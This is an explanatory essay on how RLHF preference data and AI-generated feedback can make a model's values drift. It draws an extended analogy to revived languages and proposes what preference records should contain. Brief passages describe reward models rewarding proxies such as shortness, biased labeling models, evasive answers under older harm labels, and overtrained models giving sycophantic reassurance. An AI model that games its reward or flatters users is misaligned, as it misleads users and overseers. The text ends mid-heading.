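# Keeping an AI model's values anchored to human judgment when synthetic feedback replaces people

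## Human feedback, its substitutes and revived languages

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. They learn how to treat users in a later stage, post-training, where much of what they learn about values comes from people who choose the better of two answers. The standard method for training on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since replaced a growing part of this human work with judgments collected earlier or generated by other models. A model that learns from such substitutes can drift, meaning that its answers on questions of value move away from the human judgments its developers meant it to follow.

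Some communities have revived a language from documents and recordings after its last native speakers died. They faced a related problem, because they had no native speaker to ask whether a new sentence sounded right.

### From one choice to a training signal

Decent people disagree about how to answer some requests. For example, a user writes that their father has belittled them for years and asks for help with a message breaking off contact. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a short, firm letter, with a note that the user may or may not want to leave room for reconciliation. Answer B has no letter yet and suggests talking to a counselor first, since estrangement is hard to undo. A labeler, someone the developer pays to compare answers, reads both and picks A.

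The developer keeps the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Many thousands of these pairs make up preference data. Lambert, one of the researchers behind the open Tülu models, explains in his continuously updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down human values as a formula, and because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

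"Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred one answer to the other, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. The labeler's reason isn't recorded either. Perhaps the labeler respects the user's right to decide, or perhaps B just sounded preachy. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. In early work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, labelers answered on an eight-point scale, but the training reduced each answer to a win or loss.

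No company can pay someone to read every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into one number, to score answers as the judges would. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

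P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A score therefore means nothing on its own, and no point on the scale marks an acceptable answer. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

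Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. Here the labeler picked A, so the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler had picked B, to which the model gave only 27%, the penalty would have been 1.31 and the correction to the scores would have been larger.

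If ten labelers compare the same pair and seven choose A, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The formula gives the same result if all ten are torn and each would pick A seven times out of ten, so the gap doesn't show whether the public is divided or undecided. That difference matters much more for a letter to a father than for a question about why the sky is blue. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists whether disagreement among labelers is noise or signal as an open question, and notes that the single score also has to reflect honesty, tone, length and taste.

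In the last step the language model writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight in the objective. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model gave each half the time. With the gap of 0.85 and β at 1, the objective peaks when the model gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the labelers. With β at 0.1, it peaks when the model gives A 99.98% of the time. Training can therefore turn a seven-to-three split among people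 into near-unanimity even if no label is mistaken.

### Three sources of judgment

No person judges anything during that last step. Even textbook RLHF relies on a model's prediction of how people would judge each answer. Training programs differ in what that prediction is based on and in how recently anyone has looked at the current model's answers.

Fresh human feedback means judgments of a model's current outputs, made by living people for the current round of training. Each model has its own habits of phrasing and its own mistakes, and comparisons between another model's answers are less useful for finding them. Lambert describes contracts in which a data vendor delivers batches of comparisons every week for six weeks, and notes that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. A developer who sees an odd pattern in one batch can rewrite the annotators' instructions before the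 next.

The record is the set of stored human judgments that a developer can reuse but can no longer ask the people who made them about. If a labeler preferred answer A three years ago, that preference can go into every later training run. Nobody can find out whether the labeler would have chosen differently if the father had been ill, or would make the same choice today. Preferences shift with time and with the framing of the question, which Lambert identifies as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. The answers in the record also become dated, since older models wrote them.

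Then there is extrapolation, in which a model judges answers that no person has seen. When a language model does the judging in place of a person, its output is AI feedback and the model is a labeling model. It may work from a constitution, a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Or it may work from past human choices. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study of how to train models on fewer comparisons, is

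 a recent case. For *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the researchers built a simulated labeler: a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they had trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, and a weighted coin toss picked the winner. With scores of 2 and 1, the simulated labeler would choose answer A in 73 cases out of 100. The experiment used 200,000 training requests.

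The paper defends the simulator by arguing that it is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models in the experiment, so its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to real people. That is reasonable with respect to complexity, but it doesn't show whether the simulator is right about requests the original labelers seldom saw, and a letter to an estranged father could easily be one.

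### How far substitution has gone by late 2026

Lambert writes that synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated at least in part, has "largely won" for the written answers that models imitate early in post-training. Strong models now write better examples than most people can supply at scale, with a partial exception for the hardest reasoning problems. The change came with GPT-4-class models, the first that could reliably grade answers as well as write them.

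By contrast, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI feedback costs far less and performs about as well in academic studies. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that later studies got the best results by sending hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to models.

People outside the companies don't know how much human and synthetic feedback the newest models use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's summary of its training data (2026) both list human-preference data as part of post-training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. It also raises the question of whose feedback they collect.

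Spending also suggests that AI developers still value human judgment. Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. But the people doing this work include doctors, lawyers and researchers with doctorates, and the laboratories are largely buying their expertise. A lawyer's view of a contract clause gives a developer little guidance on whether a model should help someone leave their family.

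Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. More data reduces the effect of noise. If tired labelers sometimes click the wrong button at random, their errors will mostly cancel out over a thousand labels. But if a labeling model favors counseling over estrangement, collecting a thousand of its labels won't correct that bias. The rule understates human bias, though. Labelers favor long answers and answers that flatter them, and a reward model learns those preferences too.

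Tests of general chat first showed that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback. Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control when developers shape a model's character. Requests like the one about the father belong to that part of training, so good results elsewhere are weak support for leaving them to a labeling model.

### Three revived languages

The revival of Kaurna, the language of the Adelaide Plains in South Australia, relies mainly on what two German missionaries, Christian Teichelmann and Clamor Schürmann, wrote down in the mid-nineteenth century. In *Authenticity and the correction of errors in the context of language reclamation*, Amery, a linguist who took part in the work, describes a language that people rebuilt without native speakers to consult. When Amery wrote this, Kaurna still had no native speakers, and everyone who spoke it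 had grown up with English.

The break was less severe for Manx, a Celtic language of the Isle of Man. Ned Maddrell, by most accounts its last native speaker, died in 1974, and by then revivalists had spent years recording and imitating him and other elderly speakers. They also had texts, above all an eighteenth-century translation of the Bible. *Continuity and hybridity in language revival* (Lewin, 2021) puts the number of speakers today at several hundred. Most learned Manx as teenagers or adults or, since 2001, at a primary school that teaches in it. Few families pass it on at home.

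Hebrew went further than either. Its revivalists first spoke Yiddish and other languages, but their communities switched to Hebrew quickly and completely. Their children grew up speaking it, and it then passed from parent to child like any other language. Lewin considers Manx more typical, since most revived languages remain second languages that each new group of adults can reshape.

The parallel between these revivals and the training of language models is an inference from their shared structure. Neither the linguists nor the AI researchers draw it. A native speaker can tell when a new sentence is wrong, much as a living labeler can judge a new answer. The corpus, meaning the surviving texts and recordings, corresponds to the record. A teacher who builds a sentence by analogy with old ones is extrapolating, and carries over habits from the language they grew up with (first-language influence),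 as a labeling model carries over leanings from its own training. The three languages also differ usefully in their access to native speakers: Kaurna had only the corpus, Manx had a few years of overlap with the last people who could correct a learner, and Hebrew gained new native speakers.

The parallel has limits. A developer who stops asking people for their judgments can start again, because the people whose values a model should follow are alive. The Kaurna community cannot consult speakers of the 1840s. Linguists also take native usage as the standard of correct speech, but no one has comparable authority over the right answer about a father. Finally, a language that changes in revival may still serve its speakers well, so change alone does not prove that a revived language or a model's values have failed.

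The parallel is strongest in that both depend on what someone thought to write down. The missionaries left many hundreds of Kaurna phrases and sentences, and Amery can build new ones from them with some confidence. But how the language formed relative clauses remains largely a guess.

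## Building a record of human judgments that can be used later

Details missing from stored preference data become a problem years later, when the labelers have moved on and a model is still training on their answers. Until then, a developer who finds a comparison unclear can go back to the labeler or hire another one, so leaving the details out seems harmless. Teichelmann and Schürmann were in much the same position when they recorded the Kaurna language, because anyone puzzled by an entry could still ask a speaker.

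For the user who wants to break off contact with their father, the only record of the labeler's judgment is a mark beside A, the short, firm letter. A developer who returns to that entry in three years would want to know how strongly the labeler preferred A and why, whether other labelers disagreed, who all the labelers were, and when they answered. The developer would also need the exact question, because labelers could easily choose one letter when asked "Which answer is more helpful?" and the other when asked "Which answer would you want to receive?"

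### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady moral judgments are by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. They took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Every session included the same six comparisons twice each, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

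When a case was repeated, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. The easiest cases had one fact in favor of one patient and seven in favor of the other. In one of the hardest, the first patient had two dependents, would gain ten years of life and had no serious convictions, while the second had four dependents, would gain fifteen years and had two convictions. Answers were less stable on cases that people found difficult, and among people who took more facts into account. So instability isn't simply carelessness, and a labeler who agonizes over the letter to the father may well be less consistent than one who always sides with the user.

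Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. They compared 147 people who were stable, both in their answers to repeated cases and in the overall pattern of their choices, with 153 who were unstable in both. The error rate for the unstable group was 16 percentage points higher with models fitted to one person at a time, and 5 points higher with a small language model trained on everyone's answers. Predictions for this group also tended to be worse for sessions further from the one a model was trained on.

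Some of the gap between a model's predictions and people's answers is unavoidable. If someone departs from their settled view one time in five, a model that predicted the settled view perfectly would still get one answer in five wrong. Anyone who later checks a model against stored answers has to allow for this, or they will mistake the labelers' inconsistency for drift in the model.

Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and cutting corners, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and respect it in the second, but the choices look identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell why people change from their choices alone and need to collect their reasons as well. Their study followed laypeople making decisions about imaginary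 patients over a period of days, so it can't show how people's values change over a lifetime.

### What repetition can fix

Suppose a labeler has a settled view that A is better, and each answer they give independently misses that view 20% of the time. A developer who asks three times and takes the majority will be wrong only if at least two answers miss:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

That is about 10%. With five answers, the chance that at least three miss is about 6%.

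The assumed 20% error rate is realistic for judgments of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a study of whether people like answers that draw on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, two judgments will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will also agree 68% of the time. With so few participants, the exact match is luck, but the assumed error rate is about right.

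The same retest shows why it is worth recording the strength of a preference, which takes one extra click. Participants who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". By the same arithmetic, a single answer is wrong about 15% of the time for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The majority of five answers about a slight preference is also wrong about 15% of the time, so it is about as reliable as one answer about a strong preference.

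Repeating questions leaves fewer distinct comparisons, since 30,000 answers cover either 30,000 comparisons once or 6,000 comparisons five times. A sensible compromise is to repeat a small share and use it to estimate how reliable each labeler is on each kind of question. The repeats should be days apart, because someone who answers the same question five times in an hour will remember what they said, and the errors will no longer be independent.

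### Answers with no settled view behind them

The arithmetic also depends on people having a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often they don't. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and often gave unrelated answers. Some of these people had no opinion but answered anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Other respondents form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their eye, or misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to separate all of these responses from genuine preferences before training.

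Their examples come from two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies out of 100, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The second case looks more like a preference built on the spot, since the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers classed 25 of 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart as non-attitudes, and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, and the classification relies on the researchers' view of whether the content gave anyone a reason to care.

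The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request the researchers considered equivalent. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average. They take this as evidence that labeling errors are biased in one direction, which would undermine the usual defense of noisy data that errors cancel out over many labels. But harsh judgment may itself produce consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. If so, a developer who removed inconsistent raters to clean the data would also remove lenient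 people, and could change whose values count without realizing it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. Until someone finds out, it is safer to keep every answer and store a measure of the labeler's consistency with it.

Consistency checks also miss people who use the same word differently. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean something the user can act on and pick the letter, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive and pick the suggestion of counseling. Each could make the same choice every time, and they might disagree more about what "helpful" means than about the father.

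### Criteria that change while people grade

People's criteria for a good answer can change as they judge outputs, which makes it hard to settle the criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners build automatic checks for a simple task, in which a model had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked the model's outputs good or bad as they worked. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two had a rule that every item must be a proper noun, but wanted to relax it to most items after seeing more outputs. Others wanted to add rules when they found kinds of mistakes they hadn't imagined.

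Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way graders' criteria change as they grade. The first ten grades and the last ten may follow different rules, and no one could tell from the grades alone. One participant marked down an output they thought was acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in a longer session, because participants were adapting their rules to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce new ones. A study of nine people working with a list of names is weak evidence about moral questions. Still, if experts couldn't say in advance what counts as a good list, it is hard to believe that anyone could write a complete rule for when to help a user leave their family.

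Later researchers accept that criteria emerge from examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, an automatic scoring tool that works out its rules from what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, offer a way to detect a change in standards. They had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and slipped the same human-written idea into both. The importance the raters gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, but their scores for the repeated idea were only moderately reliable.

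Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their idea-selection system to match the first round of ratings. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they corrected for the change in the score of the idea repeated in both rounds. That change averaged 0.44 points out of 10 and could have been chance, so the correction is rough. But including an unchanged item in every round takes almost no effort, and without one a developer can't tell whether the answers improved or the judges became more generous.

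### Who answered, and what they thought they were answering

Small changes in instructions affect judgments even when annotators think the task is the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 on a scale that corrects for chance, although the annotators confirmed that both versions described the same task. Its own study with ten annotators found a similar drop.

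Many projects never state their criteria. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) explains that these projects expect a reward model to learn the criteria from the choices, especially when the labelers are experts whom nobody wants to instruct. The Community Alignment dataset is an example of better practice. Its paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), prints the exact instructions given to 3,603 people in five countries, who chose between answers according to their own opinion. Other projects ask labelers to apply a company's rules. Without the instructions, a later reader can't tell whether labelers chose an answer because they preferred it or because it fit the policy.

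Published research seldom includes enough detail to settle such questions. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine how papers from 2018 to 2025 described 2,667 annotation tasks. For about 90% of the tasks, the papers mentioned how the researchers recruited annotators, but they released guidelines for only 34%, gave the annotators' language proficiency for 24% and described any training for 19%. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers for 20 details needed to repeat a study. The median paper reported seven, even though a bare mention counted. Only about 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Both audits cover academic papers, and companies may keep fuller records in private.

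Recording labelers' backgrounds lets later users correct for who happened to answer. Suppose 60% of labelers under 35 prefer the letter to the father, but only 30% of older ones do. If four in five labelers are under 35, the letter wins with 54%. In a population split evenly between the two age groups, it would lose with 45%. A developer can make that correction years later, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends, but only if they stored the labelers' ages as well as the winner.

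Much richer records are possible. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four separate judgments of each, two from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It also records the strength of each preference, separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the time each person took. Its official labels for testing models reduce these details to a majority vote, but users can still work with the original judgments.

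### What the recorders of Kaurna and Mutsun left out

Records of revived languages have the same kinds of gaps, but these are too old for anyone to fill by asking. Besides the missing relative clauses, Amery notes that little is known about metaphor and idiom in Kaurna. A learner can therefore write a correct sentence about the sea without knowing what else the word for "sea" could suggest.

Other records are misleading. Kaurna has different endings for going to Adelaide and coming from Adelaide, but Koeler, a German observer, wrote in 1842 that the language had no way to distinguish the two. He had mistaken a pidgin that Kaurna people used with colonists for the language they spoke among themselves. Labelers, too, may give the answers they think a company wants, and a developer may mistake those answers for the labelers' own values. Amery could catch Koeler's mistake only because the missionaries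 had left a fuller account. But the missionaries also recorded both "you name" and "your name" as Kaurna phrases, and Amery can't tell whether the language was already changing or their own German and English had influenced what they wrote.

The last known fluent speaker of Mutsun, a California language, died in 1930. *Ethics and Revitalization of Dormant Languages* (Warner, Luna and Butler, 2007) reports that the meanings of words are a constant problem despite tens of thousands of pages of notes, many by an excellent linguist. Speakers and fieldworkers translated Mutsun into Spanish, and later researchers translated the Spanish into English. One researcher gave "sparrow" for a word that a naturalist working with speakers had recorded as a jay. Another word may mean "to fish", "to turn about", "to cure" or all three. A labeler's remark can be distorted in the same way if one person summarizes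 it as "respects autonomy" and another later turns that summary into a rule.

A stored comparison loses context if it leaves out the earlier conversation. A reader might judge a firm letter quite differently if the user had mentioned, three messages before, that their father was dying. An early missionary's record of Mutsun has the same defect because he sorted his sentences alphabetically, so nobody knows which sentence answered which.

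Disagreement in the notes can be useful if it is preserved. Constantine's *Language Reclamation* describes the revival of palawa kani in Tasmania from the notes of more than twenty colonial recorders. A surgeon recorded one phrase five times and translated it variously as "woe's me", "cough" and a greeting. It probably meant something like "Hello, I'm sick", which a majority vote among the translations would have hidden. The revivalists also assessed how reliable each recorder was, including which sounds the most prolific one could and couldn't hear, and they keep those assessments with every word they retrieve.

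### A specification for a usable record

These failures suggest what a developer should store while the labelers are still available.

| What to store | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation and both answers, unedited | Alphabetical sorting destroyed the context of Mutsun sentences |
| The exact instructions, including whether to give a personal opinion or apply a rule | Rewording lowered agreement between annotators; Koeler mistook a pidgin for Kaurna |
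| The choice and its strength, with "no preference" as an option | Slight preferences often reversed within three days; one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 |
| The reason, in the labeler's own words | Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell fatigue from reflection; double translation blurred Mutsun meanings |
| Every labeler's answer, kept separately | A majority vote would have hidden the likely meaning of the Tasmanian phrase |
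| Relevant background and an anonymous code for each labeler | Nobody can reweight unidentified answers or assess the reliability of unknown judges |
| The date, the position in the session and the criteria then in use | Practitioners changed their rules while grading |
| Some comparisons repeated days later, some reworded, and one unchanged item in every round | People changed 6% to 20% of their answers; Zhang and colleagues saw an apparent improvement disappear |

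Labelers' stated reasons and background details both need care. People don't always know why they chose as they did, and Keswani and colleagues found differences between the priorities participants reported and those their choices implied. A stated reason should therefore be recorded with the choice, never in place of it. Background details can identify people, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive information that a task doesn't require. For the letter to the father, it may be worth asking labelers their age and country, and perhaps whether they have ever cut off a relative, provided they are free not to answer.

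Most of the items on the list cost almost nothing to keep, because the instructions, dates and order of questions already exist on the day of collection. Collecting reasons and repeat judgments takes paid time, so a developer with little money should reserve them for questions on which decent people disagree.

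## Extending the record with model-generated judgments

Even a careful record covers only the requests and answers that labelers saw. Suppose the user who broke off contact with their father comes back a year later. The father has apologized and wants to meet, and the user asks for help declining politely. No labeler judged an answer to that request. A developer who can't ask the labelers has to get a judgment from a model, much as Amery has to build new Kaurna sentences from the phrases the missionaries wrote down.

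The developer can fit a reward model to the record, give a labeling model a constitution, write a checklist for the request, or have a model imitate particular labelers. When the human guidance doesn't cover a case, the judgment depends on what the model learned in its own training.

### Fitting a reward model to the record

A reward model needs no human work beyond the choices already in the record. It gives the same answer the same score every time, and it can score millions of answers that nobody has read.

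A reward model's weakness is that it has to infer the labelers' reasons from their choices. In the original example, answer A was a letter the user could send, and it was also short. If most of the preferred answers in the record were both useful and short, the model may learn to reward either quality. If it learns to reward shortness, it could favor a curt refusal to the father over a kind one, and no single choice in the record would show the mistake.

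The reward model also goes out of date during training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) note that it learns from the starting model's answers, while the model being trained writes answers that look less and less like them. They tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each new answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained the usual way with a labeling model of the same size.

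### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model to avoid harm without human labels about harm. They began with a model that had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

In the first stage, this model answered a request designed to elicit a harmful response, criticized its answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. It then criticized that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against the idea. The model revised its answer to each request four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

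The second stage produces the judgments. The fresh model writes two answers to each request, and a labeling model compares them using one randomly chosen principle. The label is the probability the labeling model gives to each answer, so a pair can count as 70% for A rather than a full win for A. When the labeling model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

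Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and the new models almost never evaded sensitive questions. Some of that advantage probably came from better instructions. The older human labels came from people who had simply chosen the less harmful answer, which tended to reward evasion, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that gave reasons. With too much training, models began telling users who had asked offensive questions that "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

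People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful requests, and they made every comparison about helpfulness. But a page of principles replaced tens of thousands of their choices about harm. A developer can read a page like that and change it without hiring people to label the data again.

Short principles leave a lot open to interpretation, whoever writes them. Under one of the 16, the labeling model picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A wise person might help with the letter to the father, or might suggest a counselor first. The principle doesn't settle which, so the model's choice has to come from its training.

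### Rubrics for single requests

A rubric is more specific because it lists what a good answer to one request should contain. The labeling model marks each item as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* gives an example for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while softer items cover whether the writing is clear and engaging.

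For the original request about the father, a rubric might give 5 points for a letter the user can send, 3 for mentioning that estrangement is hard to undo, and 3 for pointing to support such as a counselor. Answer A meets only the first item and earns 5 points, while answer B meets the other two and earns 6. If the support item is worth only 1 point, A wins 5 to 4. Any two graders would agree about which items each answer meets, but which answer wins depends on how someone chose to weight them.

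The amount of human input in rubrics varies widely. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes HealthBench, a test of medical chat with 48,562 criteria written by people. In training, a language model usually writes the rubric from a template. One template that Lambert reprints calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 and deductions for common mistakes. It also includes an ideal answer to work from, which a developer can find for a physics question but not for a question about a father. Lambert considers the gains from rubrics well established for scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, but this is weaker support for using them on questions of value.

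### Imitating individual labelers

Reward models, constitutions and rubrics usually produce one verdict for everyone. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) tries to predict how a particular person would judge a new pair of answers. For the study, 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments of helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing A, B or neutral. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The software also logged what they clicked on and how long they read.

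For each annotator, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as examples and used the other 60 as a test. They showed a language model one to eight of the examples, with or without the spoken reasons and the click logs. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference, and then which answer they would prefer.

Without examples, the language models matched a person's harmlessness judgments 45% of the time and their helpfulness judgments 50% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Averaged over every combination of model and examples, PersonaJudge reached 48% and 51%. The setup the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their spoken reasons, reached 58% and 56%, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without examples. The click logs often made predictions worse.

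Some of the improvement came from fitting the individual annotator, since accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points when the examples came from somebody else. On the pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted that annotator's choice a little over a third of the time, while a method that predicts the majority would always be wrong. But it didn't reliably beat simply predicting each person's most common answer, and it did worst with people who often chose neutral or often disagreed with others. An imitation of the labelers would therefore fail to represent many of the people who were torn about the letter to the father, who may have thought about it hardest.

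He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to repeat a judgment, so it's unclear how much better a prediction could be. In the retest of personalized answers described earlier, people matched their own choices only 68% of the time, so 58% looks less poor. The models were also old by late 2026. For someone building a record, the more useful result is that reasons helped and clicks didn't, though reasons took about five times as long to collect.

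### How AI feedback compares with human labels

The best evidence for AI feedback comes from experiments in which researchers train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people to compare the results. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful conversation. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. People who compared the two trained models directly were evenly split on summaries and almost evenly split on conversation. In a test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model.

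*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI judges are also more consistent than people, who get tired and interpret instructions differently. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 or more in 2026, and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. At those prices, a developer could have a model judge each pair under several principles for less than a person would charge to judge it once.

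Some of the published success of AI feedback may come from using a stronger model rather than from the feedback itself. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined a common recipe in which a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's choices between answers. The second step could raise scores by more than 10 points. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers, with no feedback step, did as well or better, which means much of the benefit came from the stronger model.

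Model judges also agree with people on single comparisons less often than the overall results suggest. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 models with downloadable weights against human labels, showing each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for position. The judges agreed with the human label 58% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 61% on another safety dataset, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed only 46% of the time on a set of pairs built so that the better-looking answer was the worse one.

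Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, and it chose the right answer in 85% of those misleading pairs. The activations contained the relevant information, but superficial features had outweighed it in the judges' verdicts. On Anthropic's data, the classifier did slightly worse than the judges' own verdicts. Noisy labels limit what any method could achieve on that dataset, but the result gives no reason to hope that a better way of reading the judges would reveal what people wanted there.

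When two trained models tie at 50% overall, that result is an average over thousands of requests. The models could differ consistently on the few dozen requests that involve estrangement, and the overall result would still stay close to 50%.

### Why more labels can't fix a bias

Lambert's rule that human data is noisy and AI feedback biased is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 55% of people would choose the letter to the father and 45% would choose the suggestion of a counselor. Labelers misread 10% of the comparisons at random. A loses a tenth of its own votes and gains a tenth of B's:

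0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 54%

A is still ahead. Now suppose a labeling model never misreads anything but leans toward counseling, and so turns 15% of the A judgments into B:

0.85 × 55% = 46.75%

With 100 of the noisy human labels, B would come out ahead by bad luck roughly one time in five, and with 10,000 it almost never would. With the labeling model, B usually wins, and collecting more labels makes that error more likely. A still wins by luck about one time in five at 100 labels but almost never at 10,000, so the developer can end up almost certain of the wrong answer.

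Random errors can reverse this majority only if they affect more than half of all labels, but errors that all favor the other option reverse it once they affect just over 9% of the A judgments.

The usual check on a labeling model is how often it agrees with people, but here that check would make the worse labeler look better. The model changes 15% of 55%, or about 8% of all labels, so it agrees with people 92% of the time. The human labelers, who make random mistakes, agree only 90% of the time.

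Training then enlarges the difference. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, as in the earlier example of the seven-to-three split, the trained model would write the letter 88% of the time with perfect labels, 83% with the noisy human labels, and 21% with the labeling model's labels.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* states this idea in a formula, where an AI judge's reward equals the true reward plus a bias that depends on the input. Removing that bias requires evidence from outside the labeling model. *ABC-Align* (2026) presents a method for doing so with a smaller number of reliable labels.

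The 15% in this example is invented. Researchers have measured some real leanings, though, and have begun to trace where they come from.

### Labeling models that favor their own answers

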